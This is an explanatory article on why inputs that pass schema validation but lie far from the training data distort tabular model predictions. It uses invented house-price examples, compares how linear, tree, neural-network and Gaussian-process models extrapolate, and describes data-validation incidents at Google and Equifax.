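# Valid but extreme inputs to prediction models: why they distort predictions, how unsupervised detectors flag them, and how to find the sensitive features

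## What a schema checks and what it cannot see

Many prediction models use data in tables, where each row is a record (a house, a loan applicant, a patient) and each column is a feature (floor area, income, heart rate). The model learns from past records how the features relate to an outcome, such as sale price, and predicts that outcome for new records. Before a new record reaches the model, a program usually checks it against a schema, a list of rules on field names, types, allowed values and ranges. This check, called schema validation, catches a missing field, a word in place of a number, or a negative floor area.

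A valid outlier is a record that passes schema validation but lies far from the training data, in one feature or in a combination of features. The model will usually still return a prediction, in the same form as any other. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that input errors can cancel any gains engineers have made in speed and accuracy.

### What the rules state

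JSON Schema is a common language for writing such rules; JSON is a text format for structured data. Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2020), in *JSON Schema Validation*, define its keywords, and five of them cover most of what a schema states about a table:

- `type` fixes the kind of value, such as a string, a number or an integer.
- `enum` lists the allowed values, and a value passes only if it equals one of them.
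- `minimum` and `maximum` set the lowest and highest permitted number, and both limits are inclusive.
- `required` lists the fields that a record must contain.

A schema enforces only the constraints its author includes. Without `required`, every field is optional, and without `maximum`, a number of any size passes. The `format` keyword covers strings such as dates and email addresses, but by default it only annotates a value and doesn't reject invalid ones. Even when format checking is switched on, Wright and colleagues ask only for a syntax check, so the software isn't expected to send a message to find out whether an email address exists.

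The training data play no part in any of this. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a working draft for a future standard, make the point almost by definition. In their account a schema describes a set of documents, and a validator tests whether an input belongs to the set. A keyword may not accept or reject an input because of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the input itself. The records that a model learned from are a third factor. An engineer can copy some facts about them into the schema, as numbers, but the validator has no other access to them. (The draft allows for separate checks against outside data and leaves them out of its scope.)

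Rules can link fields. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for automated data agents, includes a sample rule that deletes any row in which a contract's end date falls before its start date. JSON Schema cannot express this rule because it has no keyword that compares one field's value with another's. Its `if` and `then` keywords link fields only through fixed values, for instance by requiring at least two rooms when the floor area is 150 m² or more. Somebody also has to think of each such rule in advance, and a table with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features and 19,600 triples.

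Some validation tools also compare whole datasets. In TensorFlow's guide to its data-validation library, a schema limits how much live data may differ from training data. In the guide's example, the share of one payment type differs by about 4.4 percentage points, and the library raises an alert because the limit is 1 point. This check helps when many records change together, but one odd record in a batch of 10,000 moves any category's share by only about 0.01 percentage points, far below the limit.

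### Why the ranges are wider than the data

People usually set a schema's ranges according to which values are possible, but the model's training data nearly always covers a narrower range.

Published schemas can accept implausible values. *Lit2Vec* (2026), a workflow for building a collection of chemistry papers, requires a publication year between 1800 and 2100, so a paper dated 2095 passes. The sample rules in *DAComp* blank out ages above 120 as invalid but set no lower limit, so an age of −5 passes. An age of 119 also passes, whether the table lists pensioners or schoolchildren. In *An Explainable Header-Centric Framework for Large-Scale Semantic Table Interpretation* (2026), software infers what kind of quantity a column holds and then applies a range that its designers set in advance for that kind of quantity, so the range does not adapt to the values in a particular table.

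A schema's allowed ranges are wide because it has to serve next year's data as well as this year's. According to TensorFlow's guide, a schema is expected to stay fairly static while the statistics vary from one dataset to the next. TensorFlow's library can draft a schema from data, using deliberately conservative heuristics to avoid fitting it too closely to one dataset. Allowed categories are a partial exception. In the library's tutorial, the schema lists the acceptable values of each categorical feature, so a payment type missing from the list raises an alert immediately.

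A schema that limits each numeric feature to the range between its smallest and largest training values can reject many ordinary records. Suppose there are 999 training records, and the next record comes from exactly the same source. For any one continuous feature, the new value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest of the thousand and the same chance of being the smallest, so it falls outside the training range 0.2% of the time. With 100 independent features, the chance that at least one value falls outside its range, causing the schema to reject the record, is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

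### The training distribution

The training distribution is the pattern of feature values and their combinations in the data a model learned from. For example, in a table of city flats, most flats might have a floor area between 50 and 130 m², with more rooms in the larger ones.

A record is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Otherwise it is in-distribution. For example, farmhouses are OOD for a model trained on city flats.

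The term describes where a record comes from, and a single record is evidence of its source but not proof. An enormous flat may come from the same city as all the others and simply be rare, or it may come from a district that the training data left out. In practice, the model faces a similar difficulty in both cases because its training data contains few or no flats like it.

### Three house records

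The following example is invented. A model predicts house prices from two features, floor area in square metres and number of rooms. Its schema, in the keywords above, might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["area_m2", "rooms"],
  "properties": {
    "area_m2": {"type": "number", "minimum": 10, "maximum": 10000},
    "rooms": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50}
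  }
}
```

The training data occupy a small corner of what the schema permits.

| | Floor area (m²) | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Schema allows | 10 to 10,000 | 1 to 50 |
| Training data, range | 40 to 220 | 1 to 8 |
| Training data, mean | 100 | 4 |
| Training data, standard deviation | 30 | 1 |

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean. The training range covers about 1.8% of the permitted areas and 16% of the permitted room counts, hence about 0.3% of the permitted combinations. Even that overstates it, because the two features move together. Their correlation is 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. The line that best predicts rooms from area in these data is

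rooms ≈ 4 + 0.8 × (area − 100) / 30.

A 100 m² home has four rooms on this line, and a 160 m² home has 5.6. The following three new records all pass the schema.

| Record | Floor area | Rooms | Rooms on the line for that area | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,076 | 4 | 30 | A 100 m² flat, with the area in square feet |
| B | 60 | 7 | 2.9 | Unknown |
| C | 400 | 12 | 12 | A real mansion |

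Record A is an error. Someone entered the area in square feet, and 100 m² is about 1,076 square feet. The schema would almost never catch this mistake, because the figure in square feet lies between 10 and 10,000 for any home from about 1 m² to 929 m². Comparing this record with the training data would expose the error, because its area is almost five times the largest there. But a 20 m² studio would be entered as 215, which is within the training range, and only the combination of that area with a single room would look odd.

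Record B contains no extreme value. Sixty square metres is fairly small and seven rooms is a lot, but the training data include smaller homes and homes with eight rooms. The combination is very rare in the data, because seven rooms in 60 m² leaves under 9 m² per room, even counting hallways. Somebody may have dropped a digit from 160, or a landlord may have divided a flat into bedsits, but the two numbers aren't enough to tell.

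Record C is true. Both of its values lie well outside the training range, but together they match what the line predicts for a home of that size. The line is less certain there because it extrapolates beyond the training records, none of which exceeds 220 m². Large houses may well have larger rooms rather than more of them.

An extreme value is different from an extreme combination of values. Record A has both, since its area is extreme and far out of line with its room count. Record B has ordinary values in a strange combination, and record C has extreme values in a regular one. Checks that look at one feature at a time can find A and C, but they will miss B however tight the ranges are.

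A second distinction, independent of the first, is between an error and a rare but true value. The areas in A and C are both far larger than is normal in the training data, so narrowing the schema to 40–220 m² would reject both. Rejecting A would be right, but rejecting C would discard a true record by treating a value the model has not seen as impossible. Someone should correct A to 100 m² and run the model again, whereas C needs only a warning that the model's price may be poor, or a human valuer. Distance from the training data is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so the check needs outside information, such as a floor plan or a second source for the area.

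### Scores, rankings and false alarms

The schema passes all three records, so finding them requires a tool that compares records with the training data. An unsupervised detector learns what ordinary records look like without needing labelled outliers, for instance by grouping similar records into clusters. It gives each record an outlier score, which is higher the less the record resembles the training data. In an invented example, a typical flat's record might score 1.1 and a mistyped one 9.4. Each method has its own scale, so scores from different methods are not comparable.

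Researchers need labels to judge a detector, at least for a test set. They commonly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary record. Two outliers and five ordinary records make ten pairs of one outlier and one ordinary record. If the outlier scores higher in nine of those pairs, the AUROC is 90%. A detector that scores at random gets 50%. An AUROC below 50% means that ordinary records tend to score higher than outliers.

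AUROC measures how well a detector ranks records, but using the detector requires someone to choose a threshold above which it flags a record. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary records flagged at that threshold. If the detector flags 20 of 1,000 ordinary records, the rate is 2%. Whether 2% is tolerable depends on how rare outliers are. If ten of 10,000 records are outliers, a 2% rate produces about 200 false alarms, while the detector can find at most ten outliers. AUROC does not reflect this imbalance because it does not change with the proportion of outliers.

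Both figures also depend on how an outlier is defined in the test. Flagging the mansion is correct if the aim is to find records unlike the training data, but a false alarm if the aim is to find typing errors. Two evaluations of the same detector can therefore disagree and both be correct.

### "Sensitive" features

An input far from the training data does not always distort the prediction much. If a house-price model relies heavily on floor area and hardly at all on the year of the last repainting, an absurd area will distort its prediction far more than an absurd year. Here, a sensitive feature is one whose changes strongly affect the model's prediction. Work on fairness and privacy uses the same phrase for a personal attribute that calls for special protection, such as ethnicity, religion or health. A feature can be sensitive in one sense and not the other. Floor area probably has a strong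 effect on the predicted price but needs no special protection, while religion remains protected even if it has no effect on a model's predictions.

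## Why one mistyped house record gets a wrong prediction

In record A, someone entered the area of the four-room, 100 m² flat as 1,076. The size of the error in the predicted price depends on how the model extrapolates beyond 220 m², the largest area in the training data. The house-price models below are all invented, and each predicts about 270,000 for the flat when the area is correct.

### Linear models

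A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose the fitted model is

price = 50,000 + 2,000 × area + 5,000 × rooms.

The model predicts 50,000 + 200,000 + 20,000 = 270,000 for the correct record and 50,000 + 2,152,000 + 20,000 = 2,222,000 for Record A. The error of 1,952,000 is the coefficient (2,000) times the displacement (976 m² too many), and nothing in the model limits it. At the schema's maximum of 10,000 m², the predicted price would be about 20 million. A mistake in the room count has a much smaller effect, since even the schema's maximum of 50 rooms would add only 230,000.

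The same formula predicts a price of 910,000 for record C, the real mansion. That may be about right if large homes also cost 2,000 more per extra square metre. The model extends the same line for the mistyped record, but there the prediction is wrong because the recorded value is wrong.

The largest home in the training range, with 220 m² and eight rooms, would cost 530,000 under this formula. A simple check on the model's output would therefore catch the price of 2.2 million predicted for the mistyped record.

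### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each record through a series of thresholds, such as "area above 180 m²", until the record reaches a leaf. The prediction is the average price of the training homes in that leaf. Suppose a tree splits only on area, its highest threshold is 180 m², and the training homes above that threshold average 430,000. The tree then predicts 430,000 for homes of 181, 400 and 1,076 m². Its error for record A is 160,000, about a twelfth of the linear model's.

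A tree's prediction is an average of training prices, so it cannot exceed the highest one, which limits the error. A random forest averages many trees, so the same limit applies. Gradient boosting adds trees together, each correcting the errors of those before it, and its prediction also stops changing beyond the last split. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which every observation beyond the training range falls into the outermost cell. The tree-based models in that paper responded too weakly to changes in their inputs. Extrapolation probably contributed, but its effect was too small to be the only cause.

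The tree's error is smaller but harder to notice, because 430,000 is an ordinary price. An error estimate based on the spread of training prices in the leaf would not help, since it is the same at 181 m² as at 1,076 m². Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) that trees with constant leaves often become overconfident when the data shift. Fitting a line in each leaf keeps predictions from leveling off at large areas, but they note that such lines can extrapolate aggressively, which brings back the linear model's problem.

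Because their predictions level off, trees also fail when the true answer is larger than any in training. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 114 mathematics problems into tables, with each problem's quantities as columns and the exact answer as the target. They trained each model on the rows with smaller answers and tested it on the 20% with the largest. The results below are for the 100 school-level problems, with 102 training rows each. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean of the test answers, and negative for anything worse.

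| Method | Median R² on the largest answers | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four tree ensembles | −3.35 to −5.22 | 0.0–0.2% |
| Always predicting the largest training answer | −1.67 | 3.9% |
| Linear regression | −0.76 | 14.7% |
| Quadratic regression | 0.94 | 38.0% |
| Search for a formula (PySR) | 1.00 | 76.1% |

The tree ensembles did worse than a constant prediction. Methods whose form could match the true calculation did far better, so extrapolation can work when the model has the right form. However, the test is only partly relevant to record A, because its answers fall outside the training range but every main input stayed within its training range in 82.3% of the test rows. PySR's accuracy was 76.5% on those rows and 69.8% on the rest.

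Cheng and colleagues also tested tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and use a labelled table as context to predict outcomes for new rows. TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.76, the only positive median among the nine machine-learning methods they compared. The older TabPFN v2 scored −1.34. This is consistent with the finding in *From Tables to Time* (2025) that TabPFN v2's predictions stay within or close to the range of the outcomes in its context.

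### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs max(0, sum), so it is off when the sum is negative and linear when it is positive. A very small network for house prices might compute

price = 150,000 + 2,000 × max(0, area − 50) − 500 × max(0, area − 150) + 5,000 × rooms.

Each max term puts one bend in the function. Between 50 and 150 m², an extra square metre adds 2,000 to the price, and above 150 m² it adds 1,500. The correct record again gets 270,000. The function has no more bends above 150 m², so record A gets 1,759,000. The slope above 150 m² comes from the few training homes between 150 and 220 m², and the network applies it to the next 856 m² as well.

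Larger networks have many more bends, but the same thing happens far enough out. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give the argument:

1. For any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.
2. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides.
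3. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore never comes back to it.
4. A ray going outwards can cross only finitely many regions, so it ends up in one region and stays there. From that point on, the function along the ray is a straight line.

This argument doesn't establish how far from the training data the straight part begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, so in these experiments the predictions became linear almost immediately outside that range.

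They also proved a version of this for networks with two layers, under the idealised assumptions of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Take a direction v and move a distance t along it from the origin. As t grows, the slope of the network's function f approaches a constant β that depends on the direction:

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β, for any step h > 0,

and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Such a network can match a target far from the data only if the target is itself nearly straight in that direction. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

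Xu and colleagues prove that the network recovers a linear target, given enough records, if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Raw areas and room counts don't meet this condition because they are never negative. Subtracting the mean from each feature puts the average house at the origin, with training homes on all sides of it. Centering the features this way could help a network price the mansion, but the better the network extends the true trend, the closer its price for record A comes to 2.2 million.

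### Classifiers and confidence

A classifier predicts a category. Suppose one predicts whether a home will sell for more than 310,000, using the formula

logit = (area − 120) / 20, probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

At 100 m² the logit is −1 and the probability is 0.27, so the classifier predicts "no" with a confidence (the probability of the most likely class) of 0.73. At 1,076 m² the logit is 47.8, and the probability is so close to 1 (the difference is about 2 × 10⁻²¹) that a computer using ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1. If a company sends every prediction with a confidence below 0.9 to a human, the human will review the correct record but not record A.

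Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU classifiers typically become nearly certain of one class when an input is scaled up far enough. With several classes, the network computes a score for each one, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Within one linear region, the scores for an input x are Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class. If no region's V contains two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the probability of one class at αx tends to 1 as the multiplier α grows.

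Once the ray has entered its last region, the score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is that class's row of V. The gap between the leading class and any other grows linearly with α, and softmax exponentiates the gap, so the leading class's probability approaches 1. If the top two classes had identical rows, the gap between them would stay constant and they would share the probability however large α became. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network.

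The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't determine how confident a network is at any particular distance. It also requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But table columns often have no upper limit, or a very high one like the 10,000 m² in the house schema.

Multiplying x by α scales every feature, but record A has only one wrong value. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) covers the case where a single feature grows. If V has no zero entries in the last region, so that every class score there depends on every feature, the predicted probabilities approach fixed values. If no two classes respond equally to the growing feature either, one class's probability approaches 1. In one of the paper's two-feature examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points broke the no-zeros condition.

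Averaging several networks (an ensemble) doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ulmer and Cinà prove that if each network meets the no-zeros condition, four common uncertainty scores also settle at fixed values, including scores that measure disagreement within an ensemble. Such a score may settle at a high value if the networks end up favouring different classes, but this isn't guaranteed. According to the paper, these scores had already missed out-of-distribution patients in earlier experiments on medical tables.

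However, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input, which for house prices under squared error would be the average price. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed offsets determined most of the output.

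The eight datasets contain only images and text, however, and the shifts were changes such as noise, rotation or a different drawing style, which alter the pattern of an input with thousands of values. Record A has only two values. One is about ten times too large, which makes the signal in the small network above stronger. The theorems are therefore a better guide to record A than the image experiments.

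### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a model that starts from a prior, meaning an assumed average and spread of the outcome before it uses any data. It then adjusts the prediction according to nearby training records. A function called the kernel sets how strongly two records influence each other. The widely used squared-exponential kernel is proportional to exp(−d² / 2l²), where d is the distance between the records and l is a length scale. In the usual formula, which Ambrogioni (2023), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, gives for a prior mean of zero, the prediction for a new record is

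m + k(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m).

Here m is the prior mean, y is the vector of training outcomes, and σ² is the noise variance. K is the matrix of kernel values between training records, I is the identity matrix, and k is the vector of kernel values between the new record and each training record.

Suppose m is the average training price of 270,000, the prior standard deviation is 65,000, and the length scale for area is 50 m². Record A's area is 856 m² from the nearest training value, or about 17 length scales. The kernel value is then around 10⁻⁶⁴ of its maximum. Every entry of k is practically zero, so the prediction returns to 270,000. The uncertainty also returns to its prior value, as *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016) illustrates. The 95% range therefore runs from about 143,000 to 397,000.

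The price is exactly right only because record A's flat happens to have the average area and number of rooms. A 200 m² house with seven rooms and its area entered as 2,153 would also get 270,000, although the linear model predicts 485,000 for the correct record. The wide range is a useful warning, but it is no wider than the prior. For the mansion, the range ends below 400,000, while the linear model predicts 910,000.

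Ambrogioni argues that the nearest known value is usually a better guess than the average, so he designed kernels that keep predictions near that value. In a test on stock prices, his kernels had an average loss of 4 to 10, compared with 74 to 76 for the common ones. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) notes that reliable extrapolation needs either a non-zero prior mean function or a kernel that reaches beyond nearby points.

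The tree model of Andonovikj and colleagues puts a Gaussian process in each leaf. Near the centre of a leaf's training records, the model returns the leaf's average. Further out, it shifts smoothly to the Gaussian process. In their illustration, the prediction continues the trend of the data and its uncertainty range widens with distance. For record A, continuing the trend would again give a price in the millions, but with a wide uncertainty range.

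These are the four models' prices side by side:

| Model | Correct record (100 m², 4 rooms) | Record A (1,076 m², 4 rooms) | Record C (400 m², 12 rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 270,000 | 2,222,000 | 910,000 |
| Decision tree | 270,000 | 430,000 | 430,000 |
| Small ReLU network | 270,000 | 1,759,000 | 785,000 |
| Gaussian process | 270,000 | 270,000 | about 270,000 |

### Scaling and logarithms

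Engineers usually transform numeric features before a model uses them. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so record A's area becomes (1,076 − 100) / 30, or about 32.5. The linear model's coefficient becomes 60,000 per standard deviation. Multiplying it by the unrounded area value gives 1,952,000, the same error as before.

Min-max scaling maps the training range to the interval from 0 to 1. Values outside the training range fall outside that interval, so record A's area becomes (1,076 − 40) / 180 = 5.8. If such an error got into the training data, the maximum would be 1,076 and all the ordinary homes would be squeezed between 0 and 0.17. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns of this squeezing and recommends robust scaling for skewed data. Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile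 range, the width of the middle half of the data.

Taking the logarithm of area reduces the error. Suppose a model adds 200,000 for each unit of ln(area), which matches the linear model's slope at 100 m². Record A's ln(area) is too high by ln(10.76) = 2.38, so its predicted price rises by about 475,000, reaching 745,000. The error still has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. If the model also predicts the logarithm of the price, much of the benefit disappears. With the same slope at 100 m², record A's predicted price would be about 5.8 times the correct one, or 1.57 million.

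None of these changes affects a decision tree much, because a tree uses only the order of the values. For neural networks, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared nine transformations on 38 datasets in *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation*, and the best choice varied with the network. Min-max scaling came last with one network design and second on regression tasks with another. They used the benchmark's standard test sets, so their results provide little evidence about how the transformations handle an area almost five times the training maximum.

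### Clipping

Clipping replaces any value outside the training range with the nearest value inside it. Record A's area becomes 220, and the linear model gives 50,000 + 440,000 + 20,000 = 510,000. The error falls from 1,952,000 to 240,000, but the predicted price is still 89% too high, and a check on the output would no longer catch it.

For the mansion, clipping reduces the area from 400 m² to 220 and the rooms from 12 to eight, which lowers the predicted price from 910,000 to 530,000. If the linear model holds for large homes, clipping has introduced an error of 380,000 into the prediction for a correct record. Clipping doesn't change Record B, which has seven rooms in 60 m², because both values are within range, so the model still prices it at 205,000. If the true area is 160 m², the price should be 405,000, so the prediction remains 200,000 too low.

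Some models use a softer version. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, apply robust scaling in their network RealMLP and then pass each value x through

f(x) = x / √(1 + (x/3)²),

which keeps the result between −3 and 3. With a median of 100 m² and an interquartile range of 40 m², a 220 m² home gets 2.12, the mansion 2.79 and record A 2.98. The larger values keep their order but lie close together, so an outlier has limited influence on the result. RealMLP also clips its predicted values to the range of the training outcomes. Holzmüller and colleagues found this mainly useful when the network's settings were poor. On the linear model, with a highest training price of 530,000, it would give 530,000 for both record A and the mansion.

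Clipping can also hide a record from a detector that runs after it. The clipped mansion has 220 m² and eight rooms, close to the 7.2 rooms predicted for that area by the line from the training data, so it looks like an ordinary large house. The clipped record A still has an odd combination of four rooms and 220 m², but its area no longer stands out. The detector should therefore receive the original values, and the software should log each value it clips so that anyone who reads the price of 510,000 can see that the area was originally 1,076.

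## Legal but wrong values in production at Google and Equifax

In record A, one person entered one area in the wrong unit. In production, programs supply most of the values, so one mistake in the code can affect thousands of records. If an estate agency's software began sending every area in square feet, all its flats would have the same error as record A. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) counts a changed unit of measurement among the "silent" failures of data pipelines, the chains of programs that collect and prepare records for a model. The model keeps running, but its predictions probably become less accurate.

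### A feature stuck at −1

Zinkevich and colleagues built a data-validation system at Google that hundreds of product teams were using by 2019, on several petabytes of data a day. To explain the need for it, they describe how an outage can develop:

1. A model answers requests throughout the day. The system logs the feature values in each request (the serving data) and later adds the outcomes, which turns the log into the next day's training data.
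2. An engineer refactors the code that supplies the features, which means reorganising it without intending to change its results. The new code has a bug, and one integer feature is now −1 for every request in some slice of the traffic. This could happen if a lookup in another system fails and the code returns −1 as an error value.
3. The value −1 is legal, so the requests pass the schema. The model continues to make predictions, with lower accuracy for that slice.
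4. The wrong values enter the next day's training set, and the next model learns from them.

Suppose the feature is the number of apps a user installed in the past week. A user who installed 12 apps is now recorded as −1, so a linear model's prediction is wrong by 13 times the coefficient. An unusual number of records now have this value, but −1 lies just below 0, so it isn't extreme, unlike record A's area. The training data may already contain a few −1s from occasional failed lookups.

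By the next day's training, −1 is common in the training data. The new model associates it with the average outcome in the slice, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. But the model still can't distinguish a user with 12 new apps from a user with none, and a detector fitted to the new data would treat −1 as ordinary.

### Why overall accuracy can hide the fault

Suppose the slice makes up 2% of requests and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Overall accuracy then falls from 90% to 89.6%. If the team measures accuracy on 10,000 labelled requests a day, chance typically moves the overall figure by about 0.4 points from one day to the next, so the fall looks like an ordinary fluctuation. Accuracy on the roughly 200 requests in the slice typically moves by about 3 points from day to day by chance, so a 20-point fall would be obvious to anyone looking at the slice separately.

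However, the team doesn't know in advance which slice to look at. Twenty countries, five types of device and ten software versions make 1,000 combinations. Each has an average of ten labelled requests, which is too few to measure accuracy. Outcomes can also arrive late. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays, but it has the feature values immediately.

### What Google's system checks

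The system computes statistics for each batch of data, such as one day's records, and checks the batch against a schema. Unlike JSON Schema, whose rules apply to single records, this schema can also have rules for the whole batch, such as the minimum share of records in which a feature must be present. That rule could have caught the outage if the code had left the feature empty after a failed lookup, but the code filled in −1, which counts as a value. When a batch breaks a rule, the system suggests a change to the schema, and an engineer decides whether to accept it or fix the data.

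The system also compares training data with serving data, and each batch with the one before it. Zinkevich and colleagues report that one Google team used a model to decide how to collect customer feedback inside apps. The system found text values in the team's serving data that never occurred in the training data. The serving code wrote them in lower case and the training code in camel case (as in "camelCase"), so the model treated them as different values. The team converted the training values to lower case, and the model improved measurably.

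These comparisons have little time to detect the −1 outage. On the first day, −1 is common in the serving data but still rare in the training data. By the second day, the log has become the training data and −1 is about equally common in both, so if nobody acted on the first alert, there may not be another. A comparison with an older reference batch would keep raising the alert until someone fixed the bug or replaced the reference.

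Finally, the system generates artificial records that satisfy the schema and runs the training code on them. Suppose that code takes the logarithm of the number of new apps. The schema allows −1, which has no real logarithm, so a generated record with −1 can make the code fail in a test rather than in production. The engineer then has to correct either the code or the schema. Because the test checks the training code against the schema, it would not find the bug in the outage, which is in the serving code and produces only legal values.

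### Measuring how much a feature has changed

Two batches never have exactly the same distribution, so the system needs a measure of the difference and a limit. The chi-square test is a standard choice. For each value of a feature, it compares the observed count O with the count E expected from the reference data, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

The test raises an alarm if this sum is larger than chance would usually produce. With very large batches, almost any difference is enough to raise an alarm, including changes so small that hardly any team would want to investigate them. When Zinkevich and colleagues altered 10,000 of 100 million points, or 0.01%, the test raised an alarm in 7 of 10 trials.

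This happens because, for a fixed change in the shares, χ² grows in proportion to batch size. Suppose a value normally accounts for 1% of records and its share rises to 1.01%. In a batch of 100 million, the expected count is 1,000,000 and the observed count 1,010,000, so this value alone adds 10,000² / 1,000,000 = 100 to χ². For a feature with four values, the test at the usual 5% level raises an alarm at about 7.8. In a batch of 10,000, the same change in share is one extra record and adds 0.01.

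Google's system instead uses the largest change in any value's frequency. If pᵥ and qᵥ are the shares of value v in the two batches, the distance is

d = maxᵥ |pᵥ − qᵥ|.

Changing 0.01% of the records moves this distance by at most 0.01 percentage points, whatever the batch size. An engineer can set the limit without knowing any statistics, for instance by allowing each value's share to change by at most one percentage point. The measure also identifies the value whose share changed most. In the following invented example, the bug affects 5% of requests, and the affected users are otherwise typical.

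| New apps in the past week | Reference batch | Batch with the bug | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lookup failed) | 1.00% | 5.95% | +4.95 |
| 0 | 40.00% | 38.00% | −2.00 |
| 1 | 35.00% | 33.25% | −1.75 |
| 2 or more | 24.00% | 22.80% | −1.20 |

The distance is 4.95 points, and the alert shows the value −1. An engineer who knows that −1 means a failed lookup has a good idea of where to search.

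A fixed limit can also miss errors. If the bug affected only 0.5% of requests, the share of −1 would rise by about 0.5 points and stay under a one-point limit, even though every affected record would be wrong. The limit would also miss the bug if the company rolled out the faulty code to 5% of requests in ten equal daily steps and compared each day only with the day before, because each daily rise would be about 0.5 points. For continuous features such as floor area, where most values occur only once, the values must be grouped into ranges before the measure is useful.

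Google released the software as an open-source library, TensorFlow Data Validation. *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* (Mewald and Polyzotis, 2018) argues that production data are too large to inspect by hand and often arrive continuously. The payment-type alert in TensorFlow's guide uses the same largest-change measure.

### What happened to the alerts

Zinkevich and colleagues also studied alerts in more than 700 of Google's pipelines. Alerts for numeric values outside their allowed range fired in 1% of the pipelines, and teams fixed the problem in 77% of the cases where they fired. This suggests that engineers took most of these alerts seriously, but 1% is only about seven pipelines, so the 77% is based on few cases.

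The 1% is weak evidence of how often legal but wrong values occur, because this type of alert fires only when a value falls outside the declared range, and the −1 in the outage was within that range. The rate could be low because Google's numeric data were mostly clean, or because the ranges were too wide to catch most errors.

The app recommender in Google Play provides the clearest evidence that such problems matter. The team compared serving and training data and found a few features that were always present in training but always missing from the serving logs. Removing this difference raised the rate of app installs on the store's main page by 2%. Missing features are easier to detect than a legal −1, so the case is stronger evidence for comparing the two datasets than for any particular way of finding wrong values.

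### Equifax's fixed date

Equifax is one of the largest consumer reporting agencies in the United States. It sells lenders credit scores, which models calculate from attributes of a consumer's credit history. In spring 2022, some of these attributes were wrong for about three weeks.

According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code in its Online Model Server on 17 March 2022. After the change, the server used a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate attributes that depend on the date, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Models such as FICO's then produced scores from the incorrect attributes. The CFPB found that Equifax had introduced "test code" into a production environment. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

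Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses the number of months since a consumer last missed a payment, and the fixed date is a year in the past. A payment missed 30 months ago then appears to be 18 months old, which probably lowers the score. Both numbers are ordinary, so the record would not stand out to someone examining it. A payment missed six months ago would fall after the fixed date, so the code might return −6, or it might ignore the missed payment and raise the score.

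The public accounts of the incident don't describe Equifax's input checks, so it is not known whether the actual wrong attributes passed a schema. They do give figures for the effect on scores, which at first sight conflict:

| | Equifax, August 2022 | CFPB, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the error | 6 April 2022 | 8 April 2022 |
| Scores changed by 10 points or more | No figure | Over 600,000 consumers scored too low |
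| Scores changed by 25 points or more | Fewer than 300,000 consumers, up or down | 139,000 consumers, down |

The counts of large changes are compatible because Equifax (2022) reported shifts, which can be increases or decreases, while the CFPB reported decreases. The dates are also compatible. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* states that Equifax discovered the error in March, partly resolved it on 6 April and fully resolved it by 8 April. At least six days therefore passed between the discovery and the partial fix.

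Equifax stressed in its statement that most scores of people seeking credit in those weeks did not shift. In a follow-up two days later, Equifax (2022) added that, on its initial analysis, only a small number of consumers may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have received less favourable terms. Both could be true, since thousands of people are a small share of everyone who sought credit. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, dozens of lenders and insurers later compensated customers and recovered the cost from Equifax. The CFPB's $15 million penalty was not for the coding error alone, as it also covered separate failures in handling consumers' disputes.

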